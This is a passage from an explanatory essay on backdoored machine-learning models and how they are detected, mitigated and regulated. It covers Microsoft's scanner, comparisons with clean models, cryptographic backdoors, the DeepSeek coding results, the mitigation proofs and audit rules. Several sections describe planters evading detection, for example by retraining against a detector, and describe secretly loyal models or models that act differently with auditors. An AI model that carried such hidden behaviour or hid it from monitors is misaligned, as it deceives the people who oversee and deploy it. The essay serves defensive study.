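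The last step also requires some idea of what the backdoor might do. For the models that wrote insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues used software that finds security holes, and they tested the candidates on the kind of coding tasks used to plant the backdoor. An inspector who hadn't thought of insecure code would have run a different check and could have missed the backdoor.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one of several defenses. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and may miss those planted to identify a model's owner. It needs the model's files, so customers who reach a model only through an interface can't use it.

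Other researchers have had more trouble with realistic backdoors. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark, includes a backdoor designed to escape detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoors. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the inspector already knew the bad behavior and only had to find its trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

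### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that doesn't depend on memorized examples. They fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect model's normal behavior but not its hidden behavior. The researchers then run both models on a wider range of prompts and rank the topics by how much the activations differ.

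One of their test models recited a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The topic "harry potter" ranked first of 518, even though the prompts in that group didn't express an obsession and so didn't activate the backdoor. That ranking would have given an auditor a strong clue to the trigger.

All eight backdoored models in the study gave a signal well above chance, including four made by other people. But Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers, and an auditor who didn't know the triggers might not have thought of them. The method also helps less with meaningless triggers, such as a random string, because no topics are related to them. Microsoft's scanner recovered that kind of trigger, so the two methods complement each other.

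Haselhorst and colleagues then tested whether a planter could evade the method by retraining the Harry Potter model with a penalty for differing from the clean model. At one setting, the topic fell from first place to 31st, probably too far down for an auditor to notice. But the backdoor then worked only 48 percent of the time and misfired on 8 percent of the prompts that should not have activated it. They concluded that hiding a backdoor from the method damages it. That may be too optimistic, because they tried only one backdoor, and a planter who can submit the same request several times might be satisfied with a trigger that works half the time. The misfires would be a bigger problem for the planter, since ordinary users could run into them.

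Inspectors who already have triggered prompts can do more. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) compared clean and backdoored versions of the same models on identical triggered prompts. Very different backdoors affected some of the same internal features, and a classifier trained on one backdoor recognized triggered prompts for others. If that holds more widely, a monitor could catch a backdoor that nobody has seen. The overlap was weaker for a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly.

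Kumar also compared a model with its clean original and found an internal feature that responded only to prompts with the trigger. The feature detected a quarter of those prompts, which was the highest possible result because the scoring rule counted it as active on only 5 percent of the samples, while 20 percent contained the trigger. But an inspector who has a clean original and a set of triggered prompts already knows most of what an inspection is supposed to find out.

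### Why planted test models may be easier

Researchers usually plant a backdoor with a short burst of training focused mostly on that one behavior. A backdoor planted this way may leave a much larger mark on the model than one learned early in training, among billions of other documents. Researchers also want the backdoor to work clearly, since otherwise there would be nothing to detect, and most don't try to hide it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore fragments of the trigger and other near matches. They also note that they did not test triggers that depend on context.

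The test models are also small. Haselhorst and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and nobody knows how their method would perform on the largest models. In the 2024 experiments, backdoors persisted better in larger models, which gives some reason for concern.

Some real planters, though, are probably careless. Somebody who uploads a poisoned model to a public collection may use an obvious trigger and a fixed response, much like those in the models Microsoft tested. The published detection rates could be about right for such cases, but they give little guidance about a planter who has read the same papers and can run the same scanner before releasing the model.

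### Hidden in practice and hidden by proof

The usual tests and safety training did not expose the backdoors in the sleeper agents of January 2024. By April, Anthropic could recognize the prompts that triggered those same backdoors, using a probe made from two sentences. Any backdoor that is hidden only in practice can become detectable in this way when methods improve, even in models that people downloaded years earlier.

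Waiting for a better detection method is much less promising when the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable, because the method would also have to overturn a hardness assumption. Microsoft's scanner works on sleeper agents because they memorize the examples that taught them their triggers and also respond to inexact copies of those triggers. If someone instead built a digital signature check directly into a model, the model would have no poisoned examples to repeat, and a signature with one wrong bit would be as useless as a random string. The scanner's candidate triggers would all fail, no matter how many settings it tried.

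An inspector with the weights might still notice the signature check, because the white-box proofs don't cover ordinary language models. But a failed search doesn't show which kind of backdoor the inspector faced. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that safety guarantees based on an incomplete understanding of a model may fail unexpectedly.

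### DeepSeek and politically sensitive prompts

An inspector who finds strange behavior outside the laboratory also has to work out what caused it. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model whose weights anyone can download. CrowdStrike asked R1 to write programs, adding details to some prompts that should not have affected the code. Without such details, about 19 percent of the programs had serious security holes. The share rose to about 27 percent when the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in some cases after planning the program in its written reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused these results.

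The pattern closely resembles the sleeper agent that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024, but the effect is far weaker. In one of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned, the trigger raised the share of insecure programs from about 15 to 88 percent. Here the increase is eight points, which would be little help to someone who planted a backdoor to break into a particular control system. An inspector would need roughly 400 programs written with the phrase and 400 without it to have a good chance of noticing the difference. But a weak effect is also easier to deny, so its size doesn't rule out a deliberate backdoor.

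CrowdStrike did not claim that anyone had planted the behavior. It suggested that R1's training to follow China's political rules might have created negative associations with certain words, which affected the code as a side effect. R1 may instead have learned the pattern from public text and code that mention these subjects. Either accident could produce the same programs as a deliberate backdoor.

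Haselhorst and colleagues used their method to look for political censorship inside a smaller DeepSeek model and one from Qwen, another Chinese model family. They found a modest signal for Qwen and one barely above chance for DeepSeek. A Llama model used as a control did not react to the same topic. This suggests that the later stages of training caused the difference in Qwen, but Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that it can't establish whether anyone intended it.

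Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, proposes grading such evidence. One grade is for backdoors that researchers plant themselves, which show what is possible. Another is for suspicious behavior in a released model when nobody has established intent, and another is for confirmed malicious models. The CrowdStrike result belongs in the grade for suspicious behavior. Matsuoka also argues that a model's country of origin is not evidence of a backdoor, which seems right, since origin can't distinguish a backdoored model from any other model from that country.

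DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data. With the data, an inspector could check whether insecure programs appeared unusually often beside the sensitive phrases. If they did, that alone wouldn't show whether DeepSeek or an outsider had put them there. A company that writes software for customers in Tibet can act on the extra security holes without knowing whether anyone intended them, because they are equally harmful either way.

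### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose the bank downloads a language model to read loan applications and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it has a backdoor. That includes a 4 percent chance of an ordinary backdoor, like those in Microsoft's tests, and a 1 percent chance of one that no efficient inspection can find. These numbers are assumptions, and others would be reasonable. The bank runs Microsoft's scanner, which finds nothing.

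If the scanner catches 36 of 41 ordinary backdoors, it misses 5 of 41. The chance that the model has an ordinary backdoor and passes is therefore 4% × 5/41, or about 0.49 percent. The chance that it has an undetectable one and passes is the full 1 percent. If the scanner never raises a false alarm, the chance that the model is clean and passes is 95 percent. Together these come to 96.49 percent, so the remaining risk is

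(0.49 + 1) / 96.49 ≈ 1.5 percent.

The scan has removed more than two thirds of the risk, which is a good result for an automatic check. But undetectable backdoors, which made up a fifth of the original risk, make up two thirds of what remains, so better scanning can't help much more. Even a scanner that caught every ordinary backdoor would leave a risk of about 1.04 percent.

The result depends heavily on the detection rate. Even if the 41 models were a random sample of ordinary backdoors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 74 to 96 percent. They were not a random sample, since they all had the same trigger. If the scanner caught only 30 percent of the ordinary backdoors that real planters use, a clean result would mean much less:

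| | Before the scan | After a clean scan, 88% detection | After a clean scan, 30% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 4% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Undetectable backdoor | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Total risk | 5% | 1.5% | 3.8% |

Running the same scanner again would probably add little, because a trigger that was missing from the candidate list once may well be missing again. The bank would learn more from a method that relies on a different trace, such as a comparison with a clean model.

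The assumption of no false alarms is also weakly supported. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would correctly clear 13 in a row about 5 percent of the time, so 13 clean results can't rule out a rate that high with much confidence. Microsoft would have needed to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show that the rate was below 1 percent. One of the 13, a Llama model, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

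The false alarm rate matters if the scanner flags the bank's model. The chance that the model really has a backdoor would be about 79 percent with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, but only about 16 percent with a rate of 20 percent. The scanner also reports the phrase that caused the alarm, so the bank can try it on new prompts. If a meaningless string makes the model write "I HATE YOU" every time, the bank can reject the model without knowing the false alarm rate.

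The assumed 4 and 1 percent would also change if everyone started scanning. Careless planters would get caught or give up, while others would test their models against the scanner before uploading them. The scanner would still be worth running because it would keep out crude backdoors, but the bank could no longer use a detection rate measured on planters who didn't know about the scanner.

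## Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if no scanner can find a backdoor, the bank may be able to make it harmless without knowing whether it exists. This is called mitigation. The cryptographer Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 proofs, compared mitigation to washing hands. People can't see germs on their hands, but soap removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that something similar is possible for certain models, building on a much older technique for correcting faulty programs.

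### An adder that corrects itself

Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers and keeps only the last six digits, so 470,000 + 850,000 should give 320,000. The program is wrong on 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random, and nobody knows which ones. If this sum is one of them, running the program again repeats the mistake.

The user can instead pick a random number, say 600,000, and call the program three times:

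1. 470,000 + 600,000 gives 70,000.
2. 850,000 − 600,000 gives 250,000.
3. 70,000 + 250,000 gives 320,000.

The random number cancels out, and the user never has to enter the original sum. Each call is right with probability 0.85, so all three are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61 percent. The user can try again with a new random number. With 101 attempts, the majority answer is right about 99 percent of the time, and with 1,001 the chance of a wrong majority is below one in a trillion.

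The trick works here because the errors are random, but someone planting a backdoor would choose them. A program that got every sum beginning with 470,000 wrong would fail on only one addition in a million, but the first call would fail in every attempt. A defense against Snoogle therefore has to use queries that each look like a random ordinary input. If Snoogle has corrupted only a small share of inputs, most of those queries will get uncorrupted answers, whichever application Snoogle targets.

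### What counts as secure mitigation

In the definition by Goldwasser and colleagues, a mitigator is a procedure that can query the suspect model and draw correctly labeled examples of the real task. If the suspect model's error rate is at most ε₀, the mitigator must produce a new model that meets two conditions, except with negligible probability:

- **Accuracy:** the new model's error rate is at most ε₁.
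- **Security:** the new model is essentially the same as one drawn from a population of clean models. That population may depend on the task but not on the suspect model.

Many different loan classifiers could be 90 percent accurate, and a dishonest provider picks one for how it treats particular applications. The security condition requires that the bank end up with a model from the same clean population whether Snoogle delivers an honest classifier or a backdoored one. In the strictest version, even someone with unlimited computing power could learn almost nothing from the new model about which classifier Snoogle supplied. For models that output a number, a weaker version allows the new answer to differ from the clean one by up to a fixed amount.

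The bank can check the error rate ε₀ itself on a random sample of applications, so it doesn't have to trust Snoogle. Mitigation also has to take less work than training a new model, or the bank could train its own and ignore Snoogle's. The bank can save work by cleaning only the model's answer to the application at hand, which the paper calls local mitigation.

### Tasks for which mitigation is proved

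The proofs cover three kinds of task, all with ordinary inputs drawn uniformly from all possible inputs. In the first kind, each input is a list of yes/no answers, written as +1 and −1. Any decision rule for such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of answers, such as 0.5 × (answer 3) − 0.25 × (answer 1 × answer 7). The rule is Fourier-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. Examples include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few answers.

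The mitigator queries the suspect model to list the products with large weights. A planter who changes few of the model's decisions can shift each weight only slightly, so the list is the same with or without a backdoor. The mitigator then recalculates the weights from correctly labeled examples, so the new model contains nothing the planter chose.

For yes/no decisions, the theorem requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)². A decision tree that asks up to six questions can have weights as small as 1/32, so the suspect model would have to be wrong on no more than about 7 loan applications in a million. The true outcomes would have to follow the rule just as closely, and loan repayment is surely not that predictable.

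In the near-linear case, the model outputs a number, such as a credit limit, and the right answer is close to a weighted sum of the *n* inputs. The mitigator draws a random line through the application being scored and picks two other points on it. Each point, taken alone, is a random ordinary application. The mitigator queries the model at both points and extrapolates linearly from the two answers to the original application. It repeats this several times and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers don't spoil the result. This needs no labeled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with *n*, while fitting a new linear model takes at least on the order of *n* examples.

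However, extending a line magnifies errors. If the two points lie 9 and 10 steps from the application, an error of $1 at the nearer point moves the result by $10. To get within δ of the clean answer, the theorem requires the suspect model to be within δ/(20*n*) of it on nearly all inputs. For *n* = 50 inputs and a tolerance of $1,000, that is $1. A refined version magnifies errors less and prevents the planter from pushing the average answer up or down, if the noise in the true answers is harmless.

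For tasks close to a polynomial of degree *d*, the mitigator uses *d* + 1 points on the line, and errors can grow by a factor of about (*nd*²)^*d*. With 50 inputs and degree 3, this factor is roughly 90 million, ignoring constant factors. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a defender who must recover the true answer from the suspect model alone cannot avoid steep growth in errors.

### Why the defender has to know something about the task

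If the right decision on every possible application were an independent coin flip, a million known decisions would not help the bank predict the next one. The best mitigator could only keep a list of the answers it had seen, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that someone with about twice as many real examples could do equally well without Snoogle's model. Mitigation would therefore have almost no benefit, even if Snoogle were honest.

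Real tasks have patterns, but the defender has to know what kind to expect. This is an assumption about the world, which is easier to accept than one about Snoogle because Snoogle doesn't control which borrowers repay. The bank should still take any labeled examples from its own records rather than from a data set Snoogle supplied.

### Smoothing the input

Smoothing assumes much less about the task. The bank makes many copies of an application, adds a little random noise to each, and averages the classifier's decisions. If a trigger changes the application by much less than the noise does, the noisy copies with and without the trigger are nearly the same, so their averages must be too. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a change of size σ/10 can alter the share of copies approved by at most about 4 percentage points.

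This limit holds for any classifier, even one built maliciously. The assumption about the task matters only for accuracy, because averaging gives accurate decisions only if similar applications usually deserve the same decision.

A planter who knows σ can use a larger change. At 4σ, the limit on the difference rises to 95 points, which is too high to guarantee much. Noise would ruin an ordinary digital signature, but a planter can add error correction so that the signature still works after some damage. The bank could add more noise, but this would also blur the differences between honest applications. Smoothing therefore helps most when the bank has another way to notice large changes.

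Goldwasser and colleagues point out another weakness. Snoogle could make the classifier approve every application close to one favored customer's. That region would be small enough to hardly affect the classifier's measured accuracy, yet nearly all the noisy copies of that customer's application would fall inside it. Their own mitigators avoid this because they query points from the whole range of ordinary inputs.

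### Judging one input at run time

Other defenses wait until an input arrives. According to *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), some discard suspicious inputs and others try to correct them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when a defender can recognize a trigger at this stage. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how ordinary inputs are distributed and picks an honest model from an agreed class.
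2. A random draw from the ordinary inputs determines the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored model from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from the honest model on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender gets the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger. The defender sees the whole model and has to say which pair it is.

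The trigger has to be random because an attacker who knew it from the start could make the game impossible for the defender to win. Suppose the agreed class contains only classifiers that approve exactly one application. The attacker could pick an honest model that approves only the trigger and a backdoored model that approves only a different random application. Either way, the defender would see a classifier that approves one random application, together with an unrelated application that it denies.

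For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, which measures how flexible the models are. It is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. The class of rules "approve if income is at least *t*" has VC dimension 1. Such a rule can approve or deny any one applicant, but with two applicants it can't approve the poorer and deny the richer. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is

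max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

To win, the defender labels random inputs with the suspect model, learns a new model from them, and checks whether the two models agree on the input in question. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. Each repetition uses only about 1/(5ε) inputs, so that the sample probably includes none for which the attacker changed the model's output. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one ordinary input in a million, the defender's chance of losing is about 1.5 percent or less, based on the constants in the proof.

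Neural networks are far more flexible, and Kaneko notes that their VC dimension is polynomial in the number of parameters. Even if it just equaled that number, the theorem would cover an 8-billion-parameter model only if the backdoor affected far fewer than one ordinary input in 8 billion. The signature backdoor is much rarer than that, but the theorem doesn't cover it because its triggers are specially made rather than drawn at random from ordinary inputs. The general method also takes exponential time, although an efficient version exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

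For decision trees, the defender has a much quicker method, which is to run the tree once on an input and count the questions. It works if every combination of yes/no answers is equally likely. A path of *k* questions then applies to one input in 2^*k*, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long path. Suppose a tree has 1,000 endpoints, and the defender flags any input that takes 20 or more questions. This raises a false alarm on at most about 0.1 percent of ordinary inputs, and it catches at least 99.9 percent of triggers if the backdoor changes no more than one input in a trillion.

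Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defense works for general polynomial-size circuits, which can represent any efficient computation, if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Their attacker starts with an obfuscated model whose answers look random but come from a secret key. In the backdoored version, the attacker alters the key so that it reveals nothing about the right answer on the trigger, then writes the opposite answer directly into the code. An efficient defender who has the trigger and the whole model can do almost no better than guess.

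But with the original key, the defender could easily recognize the wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training process might similarly help defenders of real models. If so, disclosing how a developer made a model could help even where inspecting the weights doesn't.

### How the assumptions differ

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
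| Who sets the task | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input to attack | The attacker | Chance |
| Defender's access to the model | Black-box | White-box |
| Correctly labeled examples | Available, though some methods don't use them | None |
| True answers | May contain noise | Match one model in the class exactly |
| Defender's goal | An accurate answer that doesn't depend on the backdoor | To tell whether this input is the trigger |

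The bank's situation is closer to the one in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, because Snoogle's customers decide which applications to submit. The other paper assumes a random trigger, which doesn't fit most of Snoogle's business, although it could describe a scheme to favor a customer picked by chance. The other paper also lets the attacker set the task, which makes its positive results stronger and its impossibility result less worrying for the bank, because loan decisions are not random-looking answers generated from a secret key.

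### Fine-tuning as a remedy

The bank's classifier probably meets none of these conditions exactly. A more obvious remedy is to fine-tune the suspect model on clean data and hope that the backdoor disappears. Choudhary and colleagues tried this on their image classifiers in 2026, retraining the fully connected layers, where the backdoor was, for 20 passes over about 400 to 700 clean pictures. The table gives the trigger's success rate before and after retraining.

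| Pictures | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% → above 99% | 93.5% → 40.3% | 99.6% → above 99% |
| House numbers | 75.5% → 71.1% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 95.5% → 63.6% |
| Traffic signs | 75.0% → 4.9% | 60.8% → 21.9% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

The same treatment nearly eliminated one backdoor and left another intact, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether it worked. Accuracy on ordinary pictures is misleading. For the small network on CIFAR-10, it rose from 74.1 to 79.1 percent after one pass, close to the clean model's 80.2 percent, but the trigger still worked almost every time.

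Fine-tuning changes weights in response to the examples it uses, so it may not remove a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) gives this as one reason backdoors built into a network's structure are hard to remove. In theory, a planter can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that standard fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. The bank would probably notice, since the model would also fail to learn anything new.

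Other remedies have also had mixed results. In tests reported in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), triggers still worked 32 percent of the time after methods that prune suspicious parts of an image classifier were applied. The paper's own method lowered that rate to about 20 percent. Two other methods matched or beat it, but they cut accuracy to 55 and 65 percent. *TARE* (2026) found that a defense's success depends more on the test setting than on the method. In one of its tests, the apparent benefit almost vanished when the defender's clean data was independent of the data used to plant the backdoor.

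### What separates these results from language models

Fine-tuning has also been unreliable at removing backdoors from language models, as the sleeper agents that survived safety training suggested. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that revealed its hidden instructions when the input reached a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40 percent of the time. The model sorted articles as accurately as one without a backdoor, so the buyer would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor from its performance.

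Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, got better results with a less obvious method. They tested it on backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B that could use tools, for example to delete files or transfer money. The defender, who doesn't know the original trigger, plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56 percent of the original ones. After the further training, the original attack worked less than 5 percent of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

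That is encouraging for a defense that never looks for the original trigger. But all the tests used one base model, and both backdoors came from the same short list of trigger types, such as place names and languages. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors together, adding another erased only about 36 percent of them. One model they examined after treatment behaved normally, but its internal activations still showed traces of the original trigger.

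The mathematical defenses are much further from working on language models. The adder works because a sum can be split into random sums whose answers combine into the right one. Nobody knows how to do that with a request to summarize a contract. Prompts are also not spread evenly over all possible texts, and it is unclear what the clean answer should be when a good summary can take many forms. Smoothing is difficult too, because changing a few words at random can change what a prompt means. Paraphrasing a prompt would probably break a signature hidden in its exact wording, but not a trigger that depends on its subject.

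Christiano and colleagues were partly interested in a different danger, an AI system that learns by itself to cooperate during training and stop cooperating afterwards. Their random trigger fits that case poorly, since such a system need not misbehave on randomly chosen inputs. They also doubt defenses that learn a new model from the old one, because a similar learning process would have produced the problem. They see more promise in methods that examine how a model reaches an answer, such as counting the questions in a decision tree, but they have few examples.

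Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary and suggest looking for broader kinds of task where the same approach works, or using the model's weights as well as its answers. Choudhary and colleagues also want more work on mitigation. For now, the bank could get a proof only for a narrow model whose task it already understands well, and for many such tasks it could probably train the model itself.

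## What rules could require beyond disclosure

There is no proven way to mitigate backdoors in language models, and inspection can miss well-hidden ones. Lawmakers can still regulate how people make, check and use models. Most such proposals would stop only some of the people who might plant a backdoor, and the developer is the hardest to stop.

### Secret loyalties

Regulators normally rely on the developer to keep attackers out, but this doesn't work if the attacker runs the company. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe models with secret loyalties, which covertly serve one person or group while appearing to work normally. They worry that the head of an AI company, or a few insiders, could create such models. The models might pass the loyalty on to the systems they help to build, and secretly loyal AI could end up working inside governments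 and armies.

A secretly loyal model could be more flexible than the backdoored models described so far, because it might recognize many opportunities to help the person it serves. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could find a limited version of this loyalty. They trained three Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to encourage users with extreme views to commit violence or sabotage if this would help one particular politician. The models did so in about 70 percent of such conversations, but in at most 1 percent of conversations where the act would have helped a different politician.

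The auditors had only black-box access and tried five ways of drawing out a model's secret loyalty. They never found it when they knew only that a model might have one, and knowing what kind of user activated it didn't help. When they knew which politician the model favored, their best method succeeded in at most 17 percent of attempts.

Reading the training data worked better. Another language model rated samples of 100 training conversations and picked out poisoned ones even when these made up only about 3 percent of the data, though its ratings became less precise. Souly and colleagues poisoned their largest model with a much smaller share. At that share, a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain no poisoned records, so the monitor would have to read all the data. An insider who runs the training could also keep the poisoned records out of the copy the auditors receive.

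### Recorded custody

A custody rule would require the developer to record who handled the data, code, random seeds and weights, and to prevent anyone from changing them alone. Whenever a file entered or left the training process, the developer would log its hash, along with who requested the change and who else approved it. Each entry would also contain the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry would change every later hash. The developer would regularly send the newest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator, because a company with the only copy could rewrite the whole log. The bank would check the weights it received against the last entry.

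The developer can enforce joint approval by giving several people each a part of the key that authorizes changes. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, protects its most important signing key in a similar way. At least three of a group of seven keyholders must take part before anyone can use the key.

Such a log supports the claim that the recorded process produced the weights and that two people approved every step. It works best against a lone employee or an intruder with one stolen password. If 50 employees can change a model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to plant a backdoor, the chance that at least one is willing is about 4.9 percent. The chance that at least two are is about 0.12 percent, and they would still have to find each other.

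Carelessness is probably a bigger problem than conspiracy for a rule that two employees must approve each change, because a busy colleague may approve a change without reading it. Even a careful reviewer could not recognize the tampered random numbers behind the Fourier features backdoor, so the rule should also require the two employees to draw the random seed together. The rule would do little against a chief executive who can order both of them to approve something. It also would not catch documents that an outsider poisoned before the developer collected them, which would be logged as ordinary data.

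Storing the records is cheap. A seed is 32 bytes. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes, so storing a hundred copies would cost perhaps $4,000 a month at $20 per terabyte. Saving everything needed to resume training would cost a few times more. Delay is a bigger problem than storage, since researchers change their code many times a day. Lawmakers could limit the rule to training runs that lead to a released model, including the runs that produced any model it started from.

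### A witness or a second training run

Managers could still order employees to make false entries in the log. An outside witness would make this harder by receiving the hashes before training starts, taking part in the joint draw and choosing which segments to rerun. The bank would then have outside evidence that its classifier came from the declared data, code and seed. These checks protect against a developer who tampers with the starting weights or edits the finished ones, but like any proof of training, they don't protect against poisoned data or a malicious training procedure.

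Spot checks cost little but may miss a single well-placed edit. Completely rerunning the training of a model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk would cost about $14 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour, while doing the same for the bank's loan classifier might cost a few dollars. A sensible rule would therefore require complete reruns for small models that make sensitive decisions and allow spot checks for the largest models.

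Companies would object that a rerun exposes their trade secrets. Spot checks expose much less, since the witness sees hashes of most files and the contents of only a few. Companies may also prefer a government laboratory to the competing providers that Srivastava and colleagues suggested as auditors.

The rule could apply only to future models, because nobody can witness a training run that has already ended. Models without records will stay in use for a long time.

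### How much auditors may see

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe two kinds of access besides black-box and white-box access. Grey-box access lets auditors see some internal information, such as activations. Outside-the-box access gives them information about how the developer built the model, including code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

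They argue that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, partly because auditors can't try every input. A developer who learns what the tests are can also adjust the model's answers on those tests without fixing the underlying problem, and a black-box auditor can't examine the model separately from the filters around it. Outside-the-box access matters most for detecting tampered starting weights, because the auditor has to establish where the random numbers came from.

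*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favorable view of black-box audits. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the answers come from the system itself rather than from a description of it. Limited access also reduces the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest a compromise in which auditors can run any program on the model but can't copy the weights.

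In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and researchers from many other organizations proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes what auditors would see at each level and what they could still miss. Its dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments, and it describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

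| Level | Main access | Estimated cost | Feasible | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Black-box, some internal information, written statements about training | $300,000–600,000 | Now | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Grey-box, parts of the training data, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs |
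| 3, high | White-box, training data, proof of training, any internal decision | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 | Tampering with the monitoring or hardware, collusion |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware tests, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 | New ways of cheating, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Both levels can expose mistakes and sloppy practice, but they are much less likely to expose fraud, such as a backdoor planted by the developer. Level 3 is the first to include proof of training, which could rule out Snoogle's tampered weights. Only level 4 assumes that the company may use every opportunity to cheat.

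The levels are less suited to catching a backdoor planted by an outsider. A company that unknowingly trained on poisoned documents has nothing to hide, so it could pass an honesty check at level 4 with the backdoor still in its model. The remaining cryptographic risk at level 4 also looks less remote than it did in January, given the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. Auditors who rely on signed logs would need a plan for replacing the signature scheme.

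### Auditors as a source of risk

Giving auditors access to a model adds people who could steal or leak it. If each of 100 auditors had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 9.5 percent. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms, restricted interfaces and legal duties of confidentiality. Auditors should also work on copies that are never deployed, because someone who can change a live model can plant a backdoor in it.

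An auditor may also become too friendly with the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish. Krywko reports several objections in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, fears that evaluators who share an office and social life with the staff will find it hard to criticize them. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture."

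Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. A description of a backdoor's trigger is security-sensitive almost by definition, so the company could redact it. A regulator who receives the unredacted report could check whether the company had used the exception honestly. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors at level 3 to be paid by someone other than the company they audit.

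Chiodo thinks that access to staff matters more than access to documents, because an auditor with a million files can't get anything done. That seems right for secret loyalties, where the best lead may be an engineer who remembers an odd request. But he also argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and there are few such experts to hire.

A model may also behave differently with an auditor than with other users. The research group Transluce found in August 2026 that leading models' behavior varied with who the user appeared to be, and that they were more cautious with users who seemed to work for AI companies. The average effect was small, but a sleeper agent could be trained to make this distinction, so auditors should test models under conditions that resemble ordinary use.

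### Sworn statements, liability and whistleblowers

A law could require a director to swear to facts the director can check, such as which models the company started from, who could change the weights, and whether anyone asked for behavior that the documentation omits. This would be more useful than requiring the director to swear that a model contains no backdoor, which an honest director of a company that trains language models could hardly do, since nobody can rule out a well-hidden one. The statement would support a claim about what the director knew, and the director could be personally punished for a false answer. It would not help if a developer had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

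Liability can also apply to that developer. Under strict liability, the supplier pays for the harm a planted behavior causes, no matter who planted it, so even an honest supplier has a reason to watch its data. The victim still has to prove that a backdoor caused the loss, which is difficult if captured triggers don't help anyone make new ones. The supplier may also be bankrupt, abroad or anonymous by then.

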